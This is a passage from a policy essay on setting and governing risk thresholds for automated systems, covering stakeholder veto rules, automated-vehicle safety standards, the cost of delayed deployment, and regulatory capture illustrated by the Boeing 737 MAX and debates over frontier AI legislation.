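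Whoever writes the menu can also keep a larger minority from blocking a plan, because the veto rules count options. The vendor could add four near-copies of plan A that the three rural stakeholders dislike at least as much as the original. The stakeholders would then prefer only four of the nine plans (44%) to plan A, so neither veto rule would let them block it.

On a continuous menu, the choice of scale can have the same effect. Suppose the menu contains every limit from 0.01 to 4 violations per million hours. Six of the original ten stakeholders accept a limit of 0.5, and the other four prefer anything stricter. On a linear scale, the stricter limits make up 12% of the menu, so the four cannot block 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold change takes up the same space, the stricter limits make up 65%, and the four can block it under both veto rules. Engineers often use logarithmic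 scales for risk, but the mathematics of the veto rules doesn't require one.

Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine the right set of options for an AI system. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing performance measures and their thresholds together. Organisers can still make manipulation harder by letting any stakeholder add a plan, merging near-copies, fixing the scale before anyone votes, and always including the existing system as an option.

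### Strategic answers

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and Choo and colleagues deliberately leave strategic behaviour out of their model. Under either method, people can gain by lying. For example, three people who could accept plan A but prefer another can block A by calling it unacceptable and ranking it last.

In the example with three controllers, stakeholder 3 could demand a score of at least 0.38, although their true bar is 0.30. Any acceptable mixture would then have to include at least 22.5% of the cautious controller, compared with 12.5% under the true bar. If stakeholder 3 demanded 0.40, no mixture would meet every stated demand. The organisers would have a valid proof of that conflict, even though the stakeholders' real demands are compatible.

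Organisers could keep everyone's bars secret until the end, since holding out is risky for someone who doesn't know the other bars. But secrecy makes an unreasonable refusal harder to challenge. Ofgem could instead require organisations to state and justify their bars in writing before they see any proposals. A hospital, for example, would have to explain why it needs the score it says it needs.

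### Who gets the worse draw

A mixture that everyone accepts can still expose people unequally. Suppose the three controllers allow 4, 1 and 0.1 violations per million hours, and the operator mixes them in the proportions 25%, 60% and 15%. The average is about 1.6 violations per million hours, and the loosest controller causes 62% of them despite being only 25% of the mixture.

The operator could rotate the controllers so that each one runs for the same share of time in every region. It could also assign one controller to each region permanently, which would leave a quarter of the regions with 40 times the risk of the safest ones. Or it could draw one controller at random for the whole country, with a 25% chance that everyone would get the loosest. Choo and colleagues' method scores only the proportions, so it treats the three arrangements as the same unless the menu lists them separately.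 A stakeholder who rejected a mixture because one region would bear most of the risk might give answers that don't fit the model, and the organisers could then miscalculate which mixtures they would accept.

Rotation is the easiest arrangement to defend, because nobody has to accept a permanently higher risk for the benefit of people elsewhere. Bachmann and colleagues point to research on temporal fairness, which examines whether a long series of decisions keeps disregarding the same group. Ofgem could check for this using records of which controller each region had in each season.

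Switching between controllers could also disturb the grid, so the vendor would need a certificate for the whole rotating system, including handovers, as well as one for each controller.

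## Setting the performance bar

Even with a certificate for the rotating system, Ofgem would need a reason to let it replace today's control room. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, told the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission that the safest automated car is one that "never leaves the garage". Likewise, a grid controller that never acts can meet any risk threshold ε.

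A controller that does useful work can also fail to make anyone safer if no one adopts it. Suppose it would reduce severe falls in frequency from 3.8 to 0.1 per million hours, but needs so much reserve that it saves no money. No operator buys it, so the rate stays at 3.8. Dalrymple devoted part of ARIA's programme to a version of this objection, that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if verified AI were available.

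### How a backup changes the price of safety

A stricter ε usually makes a controller more cautious. It holds more reserve and sends less power through cables that might fail, which costs money. If one controller has to run the grid all year, it may have to be cautious even in ordinary hours to meet a limit that is at risk only during storms.

A backup controller can confine most of that caution to the dangerous hours. In this invented example, the main controller saves £100 million a year if it runs all the time, and the backup saves nothing:

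| Hours | Share of the year | Main controller (violations per million hours) | Backup (violations per million hours) | Yearly saving from the main controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 | £80m |
| Difficult | 9% | 2 | 0.5 | £15m |
| Extreme | 1% | 50 | 5 | £5m |

The main controller averages 0.77 violations per million hours when it runs alone. If the backup takes over in extreme hours, the average falls to 0.32 and the operator gives up £5 million of the saving. Handing over the difficult hours too reduces the average to about 0.19 and gives up another £15 million. Using the backup all year reduces it to 0.14 but leaves no saving. Using the backup in extreme hours therefore removes more than half the risk for 5% of the saving. Extending it from the extreme and difficult hours to the whole year gives up 80% of the saving to remove about a quarter of the remaining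 risk.

Here, ε cannot be lower than 0.14 because the backup has its own risks. Switching between controllers can also fail. If they switch 200 times a year and one switch in 10,000 causes a violation, switching alone adds 2.3 violations per million hours, three times the risk of running the main controller without a backup.

Whoever sets the performance bar should therefore measure savings with the backup running as often as ε requires. Otherwise, two bodies can each choose a reasonable number and together rule out every available system. For example, if Ofgem set ε at 0.2 and a government department separately demanded savings of £90 million, no arrangement of these two controllers would qualify, because they could save at most about £82 million within that limit.

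### Which human driver should a car match?

Automated driving is the fullest example of choosing a bar for an automated system. Regulators have argued mainly about the baseline, meaning which human driver to compare the car with. Between 2018 and 2022, the Law Commissions reviewed British law on vehicles that drive themselves without human monitoring. They asked whether such a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver.

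Of the 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who has no at-fault accidents. The other 38 suggested variations or alternatives. The average driver is a much lower bar than it may sound, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified.

Developers such as Mobileye and Five AI wanted a standard that self-driving cars could meet early. Five AI warned that if the standard were too high, developers would be unable to meet it or prove they had met it before deployment, and the public would miss out on the benefits in the meantime. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and several insurers preferred the standard of a careful driver, partly because they thought the public would expect it.

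An average also doesn't show which kinds of crash it permits. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. A fleet held to the average could cause some crashes like the ones they caused, and the regulator would have to count them as within the limit.

Some consultees wanted a different comparison. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety organisation, proposed comparing automated cars with the safest modern cars, which already help their drivers to steer and brake. Others thought an automated bus should have to match other buses, which are much safer than road vehicles in general.

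### How much safer people want it to be

Consultees who wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers proposed very different margins. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting at 5–10% and raising the requirement every other year. A consultant proposed 20%, and the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre. Driverless Futures?, a research project, cited early research in which a sizeable proportion of the public wanted self-driving cars to be at least 100 times safer than conventional ones, a level similar to that of rail and air travel.

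Suppose the existing grid software causes ten local outages a year and a verified controller would cause four. The margin determines whether the controller passes:

| Required improvement | Most outages allowed per year | Would the controller pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 8 | Yes |
| 75% | 2.5 | No |
| 99% (100 times safer) | 0.1 | No |

Later British researchers asked about standards rather than multiples. For the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), researchers ran six workshops in three locations. Participants moderately supported a "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They mostly described such driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. In a separate DG Cities survey, safety was not a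 priority for many respondents, but a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support.

These findings are compatible with the demand for cars 100 times safer, because people may ask for a huge multiple in the abstract and still accept a car that drives like a good driver. But they make the multiple a poor basis for a bar on its own, because someone who can recognise careful driving may not know what a hundredfold reduction in crashes would require, or what would be lost by waiting for it.

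### What Parliament decided and what it left to ministers

*Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's overview of their 2022 report, calls the required level of safety "a political question, best taken by ministers". The Commissions reasoned that it depends on whether the public accepts the remaining risk, which engineers cannot determine. Insurers agreed that ministers should decide, with advice from specialists. Many consultees did not want politicians to judge individual vehicles, so the Commissions proposed that ministers publish a measurable standard for regulators to apply. Regulators could depart from it only for cogent reasons.

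The UK Parliament went further and set a minimum itself in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The baseline for the second aim changes over time. By 2035, the government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% compared with 2022 to 2024. If human drivers achieved that on their own, a car twice as safe as today's drivers would be more dangerous than the people driving around it, but it would still pass a bar tied permanently to today's drivers.

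Ministers must consult representatives of the industry, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Ministers could therefore weaken the detailed principles with less scrutiny than they needed to introduce them, although the Act's two aims would still apply.

The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The Department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that setting one would go beyond international rules and delay the safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

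The draft has ten principles and no numerical target. The Department expects early fleets to be too small to prove a crash rate, and crash statistics are available only after a vehicle is on the road. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 that estimating automated cars' fatality rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving. Examiners will instead look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

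This approach assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as they do. The Department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, so a car could pass every behavioural test and then make a mistake that no person would. Ministers must report on the fleet's performance each year, but those reports could reveal the problem only after people had been hurt. For verified systems, a behavioural standard does have the advantage that "gives way at a crossing" is easier to write as a formal specification than "causes no more deaths than a careful driver", which requires a model of everyone else on the road.

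The trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supported both the standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets. In October 2026 the Department was about to analyse the responses. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect, so a long dispute over the bar would delay deployment.

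### The European figure and the American gap

A footnote to the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on current accidents involving cars, buses, coaches and trucks. A manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

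The manufacturer also largely determines the baseline. According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, as under ISO 21448, and identifies the services to compare its vehicle with. The 10⁻⁷ figure does not reflect how well careful drivers perform, although under the rules manufacturers are to consider that where data exist. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had wanted a requirement to beat the current accident record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, mainly to allow automated parking on a large scale, but left the figure unchanged.

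Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the EU figure would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. The figure looks less strict for a large fleet. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If each ran for ten hours a day and only just met the limit, they would kill about 1,100 people a year.

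American regulators appear to be at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. According to a notice on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory website, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) plans to ask the public how to assess the vehicles' performance. NHTSA expects to identify skills it can test objectively and metrics for predicting and tracking safety. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a nonbinding September strategy from the US Department of Transportation also promised an early notice on performance standards.

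| Rules | Baseline | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Careful and competent driver | Parliament set the minimum, and ministers propose to go no higher |
| EU | Current accident rate, as an indicative figure | The European Commission suggested it, but manufacturers may justify another |
| United Nations rules, from January 2027 | Competent and careful driver | Governments, by international agreement |
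| US federal plans | None yet, apparently | NHTSA intends to consult on how to measure performance |

A crash rate can also leave out some harms. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, for example by blocking ambulances. A car could do this without hitting anyone. The British draft has a separate principle on emergency services. Similarly, a grid regulator might require a controller to help restart the network after a blackout, however rarely the controller causes one.

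### What it costs to wait

A high bar can cause harm by keeping a worse system in use. The Law Commissions cited a 2017 RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which estimated the harm from waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. They took from it the argument that cars only 5–10% safer than human drivers would save lives at once and could then improve substantially.

The grid shows how to calculate this cost. The existing software causes ten outages a year and the verified controller would cause four. The vendor expects to have a version that causes three in two years' time. Waiting for it forgoes 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 avoided outages. The better version then prevents one more outage a year than the present one, so it takes 12 years to repay the delay, or 14 years from today. In general:

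years to repay = years of delay × (existing rate − rate available now) ÷ (rate available now − later rate)

If the grid will need a new controller in ten years anyway, the later version won't have time to make up for the delay. But if that version would cause only one outage a year, it would make up for the delay in 4 years instead of 12.

The formula gives only a weak case for early deployment if the first cars are slightly safer than people and can never improve. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, a car available now would cause 90, and a car available in ten years would cause 25. Waiting for the better car would mean 100 more deaths over those ten years, but it would make up for them in about 18 months.

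The case for early deployment is strong if systems can be upgraded later. An operator that installs the grid controller now and upgrades it in two years avoids 12 outages in the meantime and still gets the better version, so it gains nothing by waiting. Early use may even speed up improvement by revealing faults. But Direct Line, an insurer, warned the Law Commissions that early accidents could put people off automated cars for a long time. A regulator therefore needs to know whether upgrades are practical, and how much the vendor would learn from real use that it could not learn in simulation.

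Evidence since 2017 has strengthened the case for deploying the best systems early. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo supplied its own data, and other companies or British roads could produce different results. But if a car is already 85% safer than human drivers, the extra crashes during a two-year wait for one that is 90% safer would take 34 years to offset.

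A proof makes the comparison harder. If the verified controller's four outages a year are a proven upper limit while the existing software's ten are a measured average, the true gap may be larger than six. But the proof relies on the world model, and if that model is wrong, there may be no gap. Ofgem could limit the damage from such an error by starting in one region and keeping the power to switch the controller off, much as the Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers suspend an authorisation.

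### When the new outages are larger or hit different people

Counting outages treats a village and a city alike. Suppose both versions of the verified controller cause fewer outages than the existing software, but larger ones. If harm is proportional to the number of homes affected, the repayment time changes as follows:

| Size of the new outages compared with today's | Yearly harm from existing software | Yearly harm from version available now | Yearly harm from later version | Years to repay the wait |
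|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1.5 times | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 times | 10 | 12 | 9 | None, because waiting is better from the start |

If the present version's outages are 2.5 times as large, installing it makes no difference to total harm. The limit is lower if people think harm grows faster than the size of an outage. For example, if its outages are twice as large and people consider each one three times as bad, the present version does more harm than the existing software (12 compared with 10), although it cuts off fewer homes over the year. Someone has to decide how much weight to give large outages before anyone can say whether the controller passes.

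The total can also fall while some people become worse off. Suppose ten districts each have one outage a year, and with the new controller there would be four a year, all in the same rural district. The other nine districts would have none, while the rural district would have four times as many as before. Waiting two years to deploy the controller would mean 18 more outages across the nine districts and 6 fewer in the rural one. That is still a net increase of 12, but it gives the rural residents no reason to welcome the controller.

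Transport for London gave the Law Commissions figures that show how this could happen on the road. In 2019, London's traffic killed or seriously injured 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 575 people in cars. If automated cars reduced the harm to car occupants by 80% but increased the harm to everyone else by 5%, the total would fall by about 300, or 8%, which is enough to meet a bar that requires a 5% reduction. But about 157 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would die or suffer serious injuries each year.

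The Law Commissions wanted the standard to rule this out, so that no identifiable group would face a greater risk than before. Under the government's weaker draft, vehicles would have to avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group, which could permit a small increase if the overall benefit were large. On the grid, the Law Commissions' rule would block the new controller until the vendor had fixed the rural outages, and the country would have six extra outages a year in the meantime. Under the draft's wording, Ofgem would first have to decide how large an increase is disproportionate.

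## Regulatory capture: how it happens and how to detect it

When Ofgem decides how large a rise in rural outages is "disproportionate", the vendor will have lawyers and engineers arguing its case, while each rural household will have little reason to take part. Suppose a looser rule earns the vendor £10 million a year and costs 10 million households £2 each. The country would lose £10 million a year overall, but only the vendor would have enough at stake to hire a lobbyist.

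In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler built on this imbalance to argue that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to keep heavy trucks off the road. Limits tended to be looser in states with many farm trucks, and in states where railways carried goods over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. The pattern suggests that organised interests influenced the limits, but it doesn't show what the right limit was or how far any state departed from it.

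Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Suppose a citizens' panel recommended an ε of 0.01% a year for the grid controller, Ofgem proposed the same, and the final limit was 0.5% after private submissions from the vendor. That would be strong evidence of a shift, but whether it was capture would depend on the content of the submissions. Ofgem might have learned from them, for example, that no available controller could meet 0.01%.

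Few real cases leave such a clear trail, so failing to prove capture is weak evidence that a regulator is independent. A regulator can reasonably take precautions on less evidence than a critic needs for an accusation.

### How companies influence a threshold

Lobbying is the most visible method of capture, but career prospects can also influence regulators. An Ofgem engineer who hopes to join the vendor one day has a reason to avoid a fight with it, even without a job offer. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that lending staff between companies and regulators builds expertise but raises the same concern. Banning such moves could make it even harder for regulators to recruit people who understand AI, which they already struggle to do.

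Companies also have influence because they hold the data. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes capture as more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A regulator that cannot run the grid controller's world model has to accept the vendor's account of it. Too much information can have a similar effect, which *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) calls "information capture". A vendor that sent Ofgem 40,000 pages of equations would have disclosed everything in a form only its own engineers could follow.

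Shared assumptions are harder to see because nobody has to lobby for what the regulator already believes. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) includes intellectual and ideological dominance in its account of capture. If everyone who studies grid control learned the subject from the same companies, they may all assume that control-room staff will step in when the AI makes a mistake. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for such assumptions in 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI.

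Companies can also want stricter rules to keep out rivals. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. On the grid, power station owners who are paid to hold reserve would lose income to an efficient controller. They could campaign for an ε of one in a billion per hour and present it as concern for safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that professions and industries threatened by AI could also pressure the AI regulator. A very strict limit therefore does not prove that the regulator is independent.

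Companies have further openings through their seats on standards committees and by sponsoring citizens' panels whose remit they write.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of the certification work on its behalf, including safety assessments of the flight controls.

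The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on the case in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The panel did not object to delegation itself.

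Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. The FAA allows major hazards to be 10,000 times more likely than catastrophic ones and does not apply its ban on single failures to them, so MCAS could rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing also did not have to trace in detail which faults could cause an unwanted activation.

The classification relied on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, reported that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault behind the movement, so the test pilots did not face the alarms and conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the crews faced in the two accidents. During development, Boeing had also increased the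 distance MCAS could move the tail surface each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without changing the classification.

Suppose MCAS activated wrongly once per 100,000 hours, roughly the limit for a major hazard. To keep crashes below the catastrophic limit of one per billion hours, crews could fail to recover only once in 10,000 activations. If they failed once in 100, there would be a crash every ten million hours, a hundred times the allowed rate. The one-in-a-billion limit stayed in the guidance throughout, but the assumption about pilots determined how dangerous the aircraft was.

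Some people at Boeing had evidence against that assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

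Some parts of this story look more like capture than others. The Committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for instance over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those cases come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. With MCAS, the FAA seems mainly to have lacked information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system. Deception is different from capture, but a regulator that depends on a company's data is vulnerable to both.

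### Where to look in a verified system

Someone checking a verified system for capture should examine the world model and the safety specification at least as closely as ε. Each of Boeing's decisions has a counterpart on the grid:

| Boeing 737 MAX | Verified grid controller |
|---|---|
| Boeing classified unwanted activation as "major" | The vendor counts only blackouts longer than an hour as violations |
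| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds | The vendor assumes that control-room staff will override a bad command in time |
| Boeing tested the response without the alarms | The world model leaves out failed communications and false readings |
| Boeing gave MCAS more power during development | The operator connects more batteries after the vendor obtains the certificate |

Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the world model assumes that staff miss one such command in 1,000. The calculated risk is one violation in 10 million hours. If tired staff facing several alarms miss one in 20, the real risk is one violation in 200,000 hours, or 5 per million hours. That is 50 times the certified risk and worse than NESO's estimate for the whole grid today, even though ε is unchanged.

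Ofgem could look for this by making each assumption somewhat worse and rerunning the verifier. If doubling the rate of missed commands doubles the risk, while doubling a cable's failure rate adds 1%, the estimate of missed commands deserves most of the scrutiny. Ofgem should then ask who chose that estimate and on what evidence.

The direction of revisions can also help detect capture. If a vendor revised ten assumptions during certification and honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the estimated risk, all ten would lower it only about once in 1,000 cases. A one-sided record can have an innocent explanation, since engineers often start with cautious assumptions and relax them as they learn more, but it would justify asking for the revisions the vendor considered and rejected.

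### How much influence AI companies have

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how the industry influences AI policy. Experts mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Officials' deference to high-status companies and influence over the media each came up in 7. The experts mostly worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

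These figures show how often experts raised each concern, not how often companies succeeded, but they are still a useful guide to where to look for capture. For ε, agenda-setting could mean limiting a consultation to how vendors should prove they meet a limit, leaving out what the limit should be.

Later work has added some evidence on particular channels of capture. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article calling for science-based AI policy and found that 5 of its 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers might have judged the article differently had they known, though undisclosed ties don't make its arguments wrong. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined both companies' interference and governments' complicity in it.

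### Are AI companies weakening defence standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make the most direct accusation about risk thresholds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations are replacing established safety engineering with weaker methods and using an arms race with China to justify it. They call this "safety revisionism".

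Khlaaf and West's clearest example is the safety case. Engineers traditionally start with a risk threshold and use a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead describes a target "set based on a safety case", which lets the developer derive the threshold from its own argument. Khlaaf and West also object to capability tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, because general tests cannot show that a system is safe for a particular military task.

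The safety integrity levels (SILs) for systems that act only on demand show how large the gap could be. A system that fails in 5% of demands belongs in the weakest level, SIL 1. The strictest, SIL 4, requires a failure rate below 0.01%, so that system would fail at least 500 times as often as SIL 4 allows. The US military's own standard, MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West report that a Pentagon task force on generative AI chose to evaluate capabilities instead of building on such practices. The Pentagon then replaced the task force with a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and West fear that low standards in defence will spread to policing and energy, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

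Khlaaf and West show that companies use old terms in new ways and would benefit from looser limits. They do not identify a numerical limit in a defence standard that companies persuaded officials to relax, so their evidence does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test. But the 737 MAX is a reason to take their argument seriously, because it shows that a limit can stay in force while the evidence behind it gets weaker.

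They are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous AI capabilities as speculative. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack would take too much computing power to be practical. A regulator now needs capability tests as well as a safety case, though the tests are a poor substitute for one.

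Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than humans do. They propose that civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies agree on risk tolerances, leaving technologists to measure the risks.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Where Khlaaf and West fear that companies will weaken the rules, David Sacks fears that they will write strict ones. Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation on the most advanced AI:

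- Companies would assess risks before they release, train or internally use a new frontier model.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- A much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.
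- Models would have to meet safety standards that rise with their abilities.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them while makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note the counterargument that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

How strong Sacks's objection is depends on who the law would cover. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, 4% for one earning $500 million, and twice the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt the startup. But whoever defines "near" will decide which competitors must pay for assessments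 and audits.

In October, Sacks had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the largest training run a startup could afford tripled every year, a startup that can afford 10²⁴ calculations today could cross 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁶ in about four.

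Other bills use the higher threshold of 10²⁶. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a failed Utah bill that started at that threshold and reserved the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives uses the same threshold. A revenue test protects small companies better than a computing test alone, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

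Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Later evidence can test his claim, because a company seeking protection from the law would want such a process. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI rules should not protect companies from liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Both positions could cost Anthropic money.

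Sacks would rely on liability instead of approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU is strengthening its product liability rules from 9 December 2026. Liability works poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as with the grid vendor that had £100 million to lose.

The evaluators' independence is a more serious problem for Amodei's plan. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, points out that some early investors in Anthropic also fund AI safety groups, and predicts that people from those groups will advise any new agency. Sacks made a similar charge against METR. Shared funders could bias evaluators, but METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments in public. A better test would be to give several evaluators anonymised safety arguments from different companies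 and see whether evaluators with ties to Anthropic rate its arguments more favourably than the others do.

The table sets out evidence that could settle the wider charge:

| Question | Evidence of capture | Evidence against it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Small companies whose models pose little danger | Only companies whose models pose a serious danger | Frontier or near-frontier companies in Amodei's plan, but a wider group in the October draft, according to Sacks |
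| Does compliance limit liability? | Yes | No | Amodei opposes it |
| Do the leaders accept new costs? | The rules only require what they already do | The rules slow them more than their rivals | Mixed |
| Who picks the evaluators? | The companies or their investors | An agency with its own budget | Undecided |
| Whose changes survive? | The company's, against officials' reasoned objections | Officials', against the company's wishes | No law yet |

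The waiting period is the main reason for the "mixed" entry. The Townhall column puts the best open models about four months behind the leading closed ones. A 90-day delay could use up three-quarters of that lead if followers did not have to wait, but the gap might not change if everyone near the frontier did. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is some evidence that its fears are sincere, but a company with sincere fears can still favour rules that suit it.

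Other critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that large companies couldn't easily game. Both kinds of critic could be right, since a badly designed audit might burden new companies while doing little to restrain the largest ones.

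Congress has not passed the plan, so the plan has not moved any policy away from the public interest. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks has at most identified an attempt at capture. The evidence for such an attempt is weak on liability and stronger on the choice of evaluators.

### A checklist of signs and countermeasures

None of the signs below proves capture, but each is a reason to ask for the records in the middle column.

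| Sign | What to ask for | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| ε became looser after private meetings | Dated drafts and a log of contacts | Published reasons for every change |
| Only the vendor can run the world model | Results from a second model | Independent modelling capacity |
| Nearly all revisions lower the calculated risk | Every revision, including rejected ones | Outside review of the most influential assumptions |
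| Reviewers depend on the vendor for money or future work | Funding and employment records | Funding rules and a waiting period before job moves |
| The certificate is public but its assumptions are secret | The specification and a list of what the proof leaves out | Open certificates |
| Small rivals pay far more relative to the danger they pose | Costs and risks by size of company | Duties that depend on danger, with a fixed review date |
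| Affected people hear about the limit once it is final | The dates of notices and decisions | A right of challenge |

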